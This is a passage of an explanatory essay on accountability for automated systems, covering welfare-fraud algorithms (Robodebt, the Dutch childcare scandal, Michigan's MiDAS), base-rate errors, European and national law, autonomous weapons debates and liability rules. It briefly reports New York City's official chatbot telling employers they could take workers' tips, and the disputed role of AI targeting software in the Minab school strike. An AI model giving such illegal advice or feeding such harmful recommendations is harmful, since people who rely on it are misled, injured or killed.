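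The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the settlement expects to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, summarises the findings. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials preparing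 a cabinet submission in 2015. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that the commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges.

Both findings of corruption concern deception, not the averaging rule. In the cases against Cruise and Boeing, prosecutors likewise focused on what the companies had told regulators.

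### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents must be able to show that they paid their own share. For years the office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a few hundred euros might have to repay the entire year's allowance.

From 2013 the office also used a learned model to score applications for risk of error, and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Separately, fraud investigators treated dual nationality as suspicious, as NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes.

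Officials checked the files the model selected, but they did not learn why an application had scored highly. No one had to consider whether the repayment was out of proportion to the mistake. Parents lost the allowance without receiving reasons, which made it hard to appeal. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their families, although that figure does not show how many of the removals resulted from the debts.

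People outside the tax office exposed the scandal. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented parents who had all used the same childminding agency and lost their allowances. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of them. Two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions.

*‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (Dutch News, 2020) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part. The cabinet resigned the next month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed in office after the following election. Prosecutors declined to investigate the tax office, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. The data protection authority, also part of the government, fined the tax office 2.75 million euros for discriminatory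 use of nationality data.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and justice"), found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also found that managers justified fraud checks by the money they would recover, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. The committee held all three branches of government responsible and warned that the underlying patterns persisted. This is a convincing explanation, but when an inquiry blames the whole state, no particular official has to answer for a particular decision.

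### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect and penalise fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching sets of written rules.

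When an employer's wage report did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It recorded a finding of intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also recorded one if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they had indicated elsewhere that the mistake was unintentional. The software could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from error.

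The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. In one case it sought $7,095 in repaid benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

Claimants could appeal, but many didn't know there was a decision to appeal. Teddy Broe had stopped using his online account because he no longer received benefits, so he missed the agency's messages, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015. Six months later, it decided in his favour and returned the money.

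Staff handled some of the cases, but they could apply the same logic trees as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final review, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, so about 44,000 findings were wrong. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the difference between these rates does not measure how much they helped, but their involvement did not make the findings reliable. An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

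Most people whose fraud findings the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Others had been paid the right amount. Partway through its review of the cases that staff had handled, the agency traced 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Australia had independently made almost the same mistake.

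The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after problems emerged. Federal officials and the state's auditor general later criticised the system, and a lawsuit led the state to suspend collections and review old cases. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Responsibility was divided here too. One company, FAST Enterprises, programmed the rules, and another, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project and advised on policy. Both pointed out that the agency controlled the logic trees. The district court let the case against them continue because they had worked so closely with the agency.

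Two agency supervisors escaped liability in 2023 in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). American officials are immune from such suits unless they violated clearly established law, and no earlier case closely resembled this one.

The state had less protection, because Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from it for violating their constitutional right to due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. A $20 million settlement followed, and 3,206 people qualified for it, according to WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. The official who took over the unemployment programme in 2017 said she wanted to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

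### Why most fraud alerts can be wrong

A machine-learning fraud detector can do well in tests and still flag mostly honest people, because few claimants commit fraud. Suppose 1% of a million claimants commit fraud, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 people who committed fraud and 49,500 who did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
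| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 49,500 are wrong, or about 85%. In general, if p is the share of people committing fraud, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of honest people it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Because fraud is rare (a low base rate, in statistical terms), the developer would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the flags to be correct.

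A caseworker who reviews these flags sees about 11 honest people for every two committing fraud. If each file takes half an hour, reviewing the flags takes 29,250 hours, or a year's work for about 18 full-time staff. An agency that expected to save money might not hire them.

Even careful review leaves many errors. If caseworkers clear 90% of the honest people and confirm 90% of the fraud, they will accuse 4,950 honest people and 8,100 who committed fraud, so 38% of the accusations will be wrong. If time pressure leads them to clear only half of the honest people, they will accuse 24,750 honest people, and three in four accusations will be wrong.

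A caseworker who hears that the detector "catches 90% of fraud" may also assume that a flagged person is 90% likely to be guilty. The true figure here is 15%, and the agency should show it on the screen. It should also make disagreeing with the detector as easy as agreeing. In Michigan, CSG had recommended that an examiner review each of the system's proposed decisions, which would have been better than fully automatic findings. But under CSG's plan, an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so staff with heavy caseloads would have had a good reason to agree. Green's review of government policies found this kind of human oversight unreliable.

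Automated flags do much less harm if an agency treats them as a reason to look for independent evidence, such as a payslip or the employer's account. Under MiDAS and Robodebt, claimants instead had to disprove the suspicion themselves.

### Reasons and appeals

The oldest legal protections against a wrong official decision are the duty to explain it and the right to challenge it before someone independent. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments. Many countries legally require agencies to give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights.

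A reason is useful only if it identifies what the person could dispute. "Your records do not match" does not help much. "We assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight because your employer reported A$13,000 for the year" would have let many Robodebt claimants spot the mistake at once. In its notices, Michigan's agency explained why it thought it had overpaid someone but not why it thought the person had lied.

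Appeals help only the people who bring them. The claimants least likely to appeal may be ill, speak little English or fear the agency, and a successful appeal may leave the faulty rule in place for everyone else. The royal commission therefore recommended that Australia's tribunal publish its important social security rulings and that the benefits agency bring them to senior officials' attention. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a general point either to appeal or to stop using the method in all similar cases.

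### Article 22 and two European rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public services, because a parliament can use it to permit automatic benefit decisions. Article 22 covers software that follows hand-written rules as well as learned models. The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS.

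The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole, since an agency could avoid the article by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny having made any decision, and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked.

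The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. It is less clear whether it would apply to a model like the Dutch one, which selected people for checks, because a court would first have to find that the selection itself affected them significantly.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer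 may see.

Both rulings concern private credit scores, but the same regulation applies to public bodies. An agency that buys its software therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision to a claimant just because the developer keeps the method secret. But the right entitles each person only to an explanation of their own case, and an accurate explanation does not show that the rule behind the decision is lawful.

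### Changes in Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a token signature does not exempt a decision from these rules.

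These safeguards mostly apply only after a decision has been made, which may be acceptable for a parking permit but is little help to a claimant with rent due. Another British law of 2025, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, lets the welfare department require banks to identify accounts that suggest a claimant may be ineligible, for example because of high savings. Ministers promised that officials would make any decision about a claimant's benefits. The base-rate problem will matter here too, because banks will be searching so many accounts.

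Australia has moved slowly since the royal commission, which asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The commission also wanted agencies to tell people in plain language when they automate decisions and to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider both the framework and the audit body. Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026. Under a narrower change that takes effect on 10 December 2026, government agencies and many companies must describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make or substantially assist significant decisions. Robodebt claimants could not have learned from such a general notice how the government had calculated their individual debts.

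Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It requires a department to complete an impact assessment before using such a system and to publish the results. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects could be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also test for bias, give reasons and tell people how to challenge the outcome. The government updated the directive in June 2025 and gave departments with older systems until June 2026 to comply.

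The Canadian approach is the most useful of the three because it requires checks before the first letter goes out. Its enforcement is weak, because the directive is an internal government policy and departments largely assess themselves. The directive also does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

### Are caseworkers any better?

Caseworkers also make mistakes and can be inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Software that applied a written rule would at least treat identical applications the same way. The Robodebt royal commission itself accepted that automation done well can make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent, as CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* notes.

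Software can also be easier to audit because it can leave a clearer record of how it reached a decision than most caseworkers do. In the Michigan lawsuit, an agency witness gave the opinion that an examiner had made the fraud findings against a claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's records labeled each step "batch", meaning it was automatic, and showed that the steps took place within seconds of one another, between 8 pm and 1 am.

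A known error in a rule is also easier to correct in bulk. Once Australia's government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search for every debt based on averaging. The Dutch authorities, by contrast, have had to reconstruct what happened to each family.

This defence of automation is sound for simple, lawful rules applied to accurate data, such as paying everyone over a certain age the same pension. It fails when the rule is wrong, because the system then repeats the error in every case. Records help only if somebody with authority examines them. Robodebt's rule was simple enough for a tribunal member to understand, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. The defence is weakest for judgements about intent, because a caseworker who asks a few questions can learn something the data don't contain.

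### AI agents that deal with citizens

The best-documented AI agents in public services help people apply for things but do not decide what they are entitled to. In September 2025 Ukraine added an assistant to Diia, its online portal for government services. A user can ask in a chat for an official certificate of income, and the assistant orders the document from the state's systems. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would work with the AI company Anthropic on an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, beginning with advice for job seekers.

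This is a sensible place to start because a wrong certificate is easier to correct than a wrong accusation. But bad advice can still cost people money or lead them to break the law. In 2024, the news site The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

An automated assistant that fills in forms creates another risk, because the claimant normally remains responsible for what is on the form. If the assistant enters a monthly wage in the box for weekly income, the agency's records will show a false statement by the claimant. Under the Dutch and Michigan rules, such a mistake could have led to a finding of fraud. A government that offers such an assistant should keep a record of what the assistant entered and should not penalise people for its errors.

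## How do these questions differ from those about military targeting?

Much of the debate about controlling autonomous systems began with weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three common objections to such weapons. The first is that weapons of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies. The third is that when a weapon acts by itself, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a war crime or a fatal accident.

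All three also seem to apply to a driverless bus, which has to tell people from reflections, might kill someone and might leave nobody to blame. Whether they justify the same conclusion depends on how much a public service differs from a battlefield.

### Purpose, risk and deception

Weapons are meant to injure people or destroy things, whereas a bus that hits a cyclist has failed. This difference affects how designers can handle uncertainty. A bus that cannot identify an object can slow down, and its passengers arrive a little late. A weapon can hold its fire, but it is of little use to an army if it rarely shoots. Some civilian systems also cause losses deliberately, such as a relay that cuts power to a district to save the grid, but they are not installed to injure people.

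An army that sends a machine instead of soldiers protects its own side. Civilians near the target bear much of the remaining risk, and they usually have no vote in the country that deployed the weapon. A cyclist never agreed to share the road with driverless buses either, but she benefits if the roads become safer. She can also complain to a regulator, and both she and benefit claimants can vote against the politicians who allowed the systems that affect them.

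Cyclists use lights so that drivers will see them, whereas soldiers try to hide. An enemy who learns what a weapon's sensors detect can disguise a tank or make a tractor look like one, so good test results may be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in battle. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, accepts that battlefields are full of deception but argues that everyone there wants a clear distinction between fighters and civilians. That is doubtful, because guerrillas often survive by looking like civilians.

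Civilian systems have opponents too. Attackers took over the water pump in Pennsylvania, and some claimants lie to benefits agencies. In this respect, running a water network resembles warfare more than driving a taxi does.

### Different laws and different remedies

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers. Its principle of distinction forbids them to aim at civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. Its principle of proportionality forbids attacks in which they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack can therefore be lawful even if the commander knows it will probably kill some civilians.

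In civilian life, nobody is a lawful target. Safety law requires a vehicle or power station to meet a standard before and during use. Tort law determines whether an injured person can claim compensation for wrongful harm. Administrative law requires a public body to have legal authority for its decisions and to follow a fair procedure, so a benefits agency cannot defend a false debt by arguing that the error was proportionate to the money it saved.

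Legal redress is also much harder to get for victims of military targeting. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro says that "you don't really have liability in war". An army could sue the supplier of a defective weapon, but a person whom the weapon wrongly targeted has no real legal recourse. Asaro contrasts this with carmakers such as Volvo, which planned to accept full responsibility for accidents. Armies sometimes pay bereaved families voluntarily, but American law, for example, bars claims against the government over the combat activities of its forces in wartime. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, could sue, and they won hundreds of millions of dollars.

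Armies also keep much more secret than companies do. After the Tempe crash, investigators published what Uber's software had detected at each moment before the impact. Armies usually classify their target lists and sensor data, and often their investigations. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but they do this themselves and need not publish the results. Companies hide things too, but Waymo did eventually tell its state regulator how often its cars had stopped in the San Francisco power cut, whereas foreign civilians have no regulator who can demand answers from an army.

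### Intended harm and human dignity

Asaro argues that anyone who uses a weapon intends to do harm, which "carries a special legal and moral burden". He would prohibit automating decisions to use violent force, but for useful civilian systems he would focus on managing safety risks. He also worries that commanders feel less responsible for a weapon as it becomes less predictable, and would require them to show they can control it before using it.

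The difference he identifies is real, but it does not show that delegation is wrong. Most people think a soldier defending a country from invasion may intentionally kill an attacker. Supporters of a ban need a further reason why a person must make each decision to harm, and one they commonly propose is human dignity.

The International Committee of the Red Cross sets out the argument that how a person dies matters, as well as whether they die, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Because the objection is to how the decision to kill is made, it applies even if the target is lawful and the machine is more accurate than a soldier.

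Those who argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity have to explain why older weapons are different. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and someone who lays a landmine does not know who will step on it. Supporters of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argue that better sensors and freedom from fear and anger could reduce civilian deaths. It would be odd to say that a civilian's death respected her dignity because a frightened soldier caused it. The ICRC replies that claims of lower risk remain contentious without evidence and depend heavily on the circumstances.

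The dignity argument is more convincing when it concerns a person's freedom to hold back. As the ICRC points out, an autonomous weapon attacks when a target matches its programmed description, whereas a soldier can decide not to shoot a lawful target. George Orwell described making such a decision in the Spanish Civil War, when he did not fire at an enemy soldier in range, partly because the man was running half dressed and holding up his trousers. No rule required Orwell to spare the man, so a weapon that perfectly followed the laws of war could have killed him.

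This argument has little to do with driverless cars, which do not pick out people to harm. It applies better to Michigan's MiDAS, which, like a military targeting system, reduced people to entries that matched a pattern. It labelled them as fraudsters without anyone considering their explanations. The people it accused lost money and reputation rather than their lives.

### The sociopathic soldier

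The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed another argument in 2015, which Dombrovszki quotes at length. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine make these decisions, even if it selects only lawful targets.

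To support the first premise, they imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He does not enjoy hurting people, but their suffering gives him no reason to stop. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality, perhaps only because he likes following orders. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

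A driverless car does not act for moral reasons either. They give two grounds for treating it differently: people build cars for peaceful purposes, and cars rarely make life-and-death decisions. But if this distinction fails, they are prepared to conclude that perhaps no autonomous system should make such decisions.

The argument implies a stricter standard for soldiers than the laws of war, which mostly regulate what soldiers do and do not test whether they feel the moral weight of it. Armies have surely included men like the sociopath, and if he kept to the rules in every situation, his victims would have no legal complaint. Much of the unease about him may come from doubt that he would keep to them reliably, and a machine could in principle be reliable enough to remove that doubt.

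### Is there a double standard?

Dombrovszki claims that almost every argument against autonomous weapons also counts against driverless cars. He does not defend the weapons as such, but he objects that philosophers treat a problem as a reason for a ban when it concerns weapons and as a puzzle to solve when it concerns cars.

| Objection to autonomous weapons | Dombrovszki's reply | How well the reply works |
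|---|---|---|
| They make war cheaper and so more likely | So did cannon, steam power and other military inventions | It compares weapons with other weapons, so it shows no bias in favour of cars |
| They can malfunction, and enemies can hack or steal them | So can cars and smart cities, where a failure endangers civilians | Well, although armies also fight in places where civilians live |
| They cannot identify civilians or judge proportionality | City traffic is about as hard to interpret, and judging proportionality is a computation | Less well since driverless cars acquired a long safety record |
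| They cannot act for the right reasons | It is enough if commanders and politicians do | Fairly well, because a commander can be responsible for orders that others carry out |
| Nobody is responsible for their mistakes | A fatal car crash can leave the same gap | Well for blame, but not for compensation |

In 2021, Dombrovszki could fairly call the safety of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons an open empirical question. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, and the public can compare their injury record with that of human drivers. No army has published a comparable record for autonomous weapons. Compiling one would be hard because the two sides often dispute whether the people killed in a missile strike were civilians, whereas it is usually clear whom a car hit. This difference in evidence now justifies treating the two technologies somewhat differently.

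His claim about computation is also hasty. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but to judge proportionality, someone also has to decide how many civilian lives a bridge or a radar station is worth, and the law provides no common unit for comparing them.

He answers the point about how often machines make lethal decisions by leaving out the deaths of combatants, who are legitimate targets. On his count, the difference between weapons and cars is slight. But Purves and his colleagues argued that even a lawful killing requires the right reasons, so by leaving out lawful killings he assumes their argument is wrong. His reply about the chain of command is better. If a commander gives an order for good reasons and takes responsibility for it, it is less clear why whatever carries out the order must share those reasons.

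The philosopher Linda Eggert examines delegated harm in cars and weapons, and finds the same problem in both. Present AI systems cannot recognise moral considerations as such, reason about conflicts between them, or care about getting the answer right. Eggert thinks this is a reason not to delegate harmful decisions to these systems, but its strength depends on the decision. It may be decisive for sentencing a criminal and irrelevant for sorting recycling.

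Eggert also argues that cars and weapons need different rules, and that neither set should simply copy the rules for people. A car should reduce harm overall, while a weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. A driver may put their own life before the lives of strangers, but a government that approves driving software has to value all its citizens equally. Eggert would hold a weapon to stricter rules than a soldier, because a terrified soldier who kills the wrong person may have an excuse and a weapon cannot.

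Eggert also considers a choice between more harm that someone can be held responsible for and less harm that no one can. Compensation and punishment have value, but she thinks it would be perverse to prefer more victims just so that someone could answer for them. This counts against banning either technology because of the responsibility gap alone.

Even after the comparison with cars, the objection from intended harm is still a reason to demand much stronger evidence before anyone uses a weapon. The dignity objection still holds for decisions that single out a person, including some made by benefits agencies. Malfunctions and responsibility gaps are serious problems, but they are not unique to weapons.

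### Requiring approval for every action

Some critics of autonomous weapons want a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view to Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who call for a "near-time decision" by a human. Requiring such approval as a general rule for civilian systems would be dangerous.

Requiring human approval before a system acts would rule out emergency braking and the automatic protection of power grids, which has to act before a supervisor can work out what failed. Uber's test car in Tempe came close to following such a rule. Its software delayed hard braking for a second, in which a car at 44 mph travels about 20 metres.

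The value of waiting for approval depends on what happens during the wait. The person a weapon was going to attack usually stays alive while the weapon waits, but a car hits someone if its emergency brakes wait. Missile defence resembles the brakes, because the missile keeps coming. The ICRC acknowledges that people may be too slow to respond to such a threat, and some existing defences can fire by themselves.

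The demand for a human decision in military targeting suits a finding of benefit fraud much better than it suits the control of a car or a power grid. An official has time to read the file before approving the finding, and the claimant can normally keep receiving payments in the meantime. The official still needs enough time and information to disagree with the software, as the failures in Michigan showed.

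### Limits set before an attack

Wood (2026) argues that even a weapon nobody can override after launch can be under meaningful human control. He calls the demand for control over each attack a "ban in disguise", because no autonomous weapon could meet it. That demand would also prohibit missile defences that few people object to.

He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can take several precautions before launching it:

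- keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks are still in the field
- limit its range and make it switch itself off after an hour
- require several sensors to agree before it attacks
- give it a list of markings that it must never attack

If the weapon still destroys a bulldozer, the commander knowingly took that risk. Wood compares this with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot control every fragment, but is plainly responsible for throwing the grenade. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people need to be in the policy loop. Engineers control power grid relays in the same way.

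Wood disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who doubt that autonomous weapons can meet the tracking condition. He thinks the condition is too strict. He describes a thermostat that keeps its owner comfortable by cooling the room when the owner wears a thick sweater. If the owner forgets about a visitor with a medical condition, who then falls ill from the cold, Wood thinks the thermostat was still under control.

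The waterworks engineer who forgot to enter a minimum water level made a similar mistake. Her controller failed the Delft account's tracking condition, even though responsibility could be traced to her. Wood would say that she had control and used it badly. The two accounts differ more over what to call control than over who is to blame. Wood's works well for identifying a responsible person, but someone can meet its standard while behaving recklessly. He accepts, for example, that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun.

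Wood's argument works best for targets like tanks, which look much the same from one hour to the next. But a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, and the ICRC doubts that anyone could write a reliable description of an enemy combatant. Limits set an hour earlier cannot account for these changes. They also do not resolve the dignity objection, since nobody considers the particular person before the weapon fires. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and assumes that commanders are trying to obey the law.

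Wood is more worried about some systems that leave the final decision to a person. Decision-support software recommends targets, and an officer who trusts it more than their own judgement may approve whatever it suggests. He calls this "offloading" the will to a machine. In his view, an officer who approves every strike can have less control than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon within carefully chosen limits.

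### The Minab school strike

The most disputed recent case involves this kind of software. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

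Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

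These accounts could all be partly true. If the records wrongly listed the school as a military site, the software could have worked as designed, and an officer checking the same records would have seen nothing wrong. The pace may also have mattered. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people presumably shared the work, and nobody outside the military knows how long anyone spent on the school.

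Knowing that a human made the final decision therefore does little to establish responsibility. Investigators would need to find out who last checked the records, what the software recommended, who received the warnings and whether the officer had time to consider them. The NTSB publicly answered much the same questions about the Tempe crash.

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They acted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether the text should be legally binding.

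Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the talks, said the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the work to determine which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones governments could regulate.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Most governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes this group as including states that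 are merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The campaigners called it "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had warned in August that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they described as machines targeting humans autonomously. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of the 128 could still block a binding protocol when the experts finish.

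## Who should pay for the harm?

A cyclist with a broken leg has hospital bills and lost wages whether or not anyone deserves blame for the accident. If the law does not make a company, an insurer or the public pay, she bears the cost herself. Compensation can therefore help even when nobody is to blame. The choice of who pays also affects how careful companies are to prevent future accidents.

### What the victim has to prove

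Victims have to prove the most under negligence. The cyclist must show that the bus company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. If a depot manager sent the bus out with a dirty sensor, the cyclist has a good case, provided she can find out about the sensor.

Product liability depends on the condition of the bus, so even a careful developer can be liable. The injured person must prove that the bus or its software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings the test close to negligence.

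Under strict liability in its full form, a person injured by an autonomous bus has to prove only that the bus caused the injury. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, although he had not been careless himself. English courts have since narrowed that rule. Germany makes the keeper of a motor vehicle, including a driverless one, strictly liable for injuries up to a fixed limit.

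The differences matter most in the case where everyone took care and the software mistook the cyclist for a reflection.

| Rule | What the cyclist must prove | Likely result in the reflection case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused her injury | She loses |
| Product liability | A defect that caused her injury | She may win against the developer, if she can show that the failure amounts to a defect |
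| Strict liability | That the bus caused her injury | She wins |

### Why learned software makes this harder

To prove fault, a claimant usually compares what a company did with accepted practice. But there is little settled practice on how much testing in the rain is enough for learned software. Fault is also harder to prove against any one company when many contributed to the harm, which is known as the problem of many hands.

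A defect is hard to identify because there may be no broken part. An engineer can point to a burst brake pipe, but a model that misses one cyclist in a million makes that error with the same numerical weights that produce its correct answers. The developer can point out that the bus injures fewer people than human drivers do. The cyclist can reply that a better model would have detected her, but retraining a model to handle reflections might make it worse at something else, so she might need an expert to train and test an alternative to prove her point.

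To prove that a defect caused the harm, an injured person has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the defect. The developer may have replaced the software several times before the trial, and a reconstruction may not reproduce the error. The company she is suing also holds most of the evidence, such as sensor logs and old versions of the model.

### Who takes a precaution worth taking?

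Suppose a company runs a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a loss of 10 million, so the expected harm is 10,000 a year. A precaution that costs 2,000 a year and halves the risk would save 5,000 a year in expected harm, so it is worth taking. Whether the company takes it depends on how much of the loss the company would have to pay.

| Rule | Company's expected yearly cost with the precaution | Without it | Does it take the precaution? |
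|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 2,000 | 0 | No |
| Negligence | 2,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
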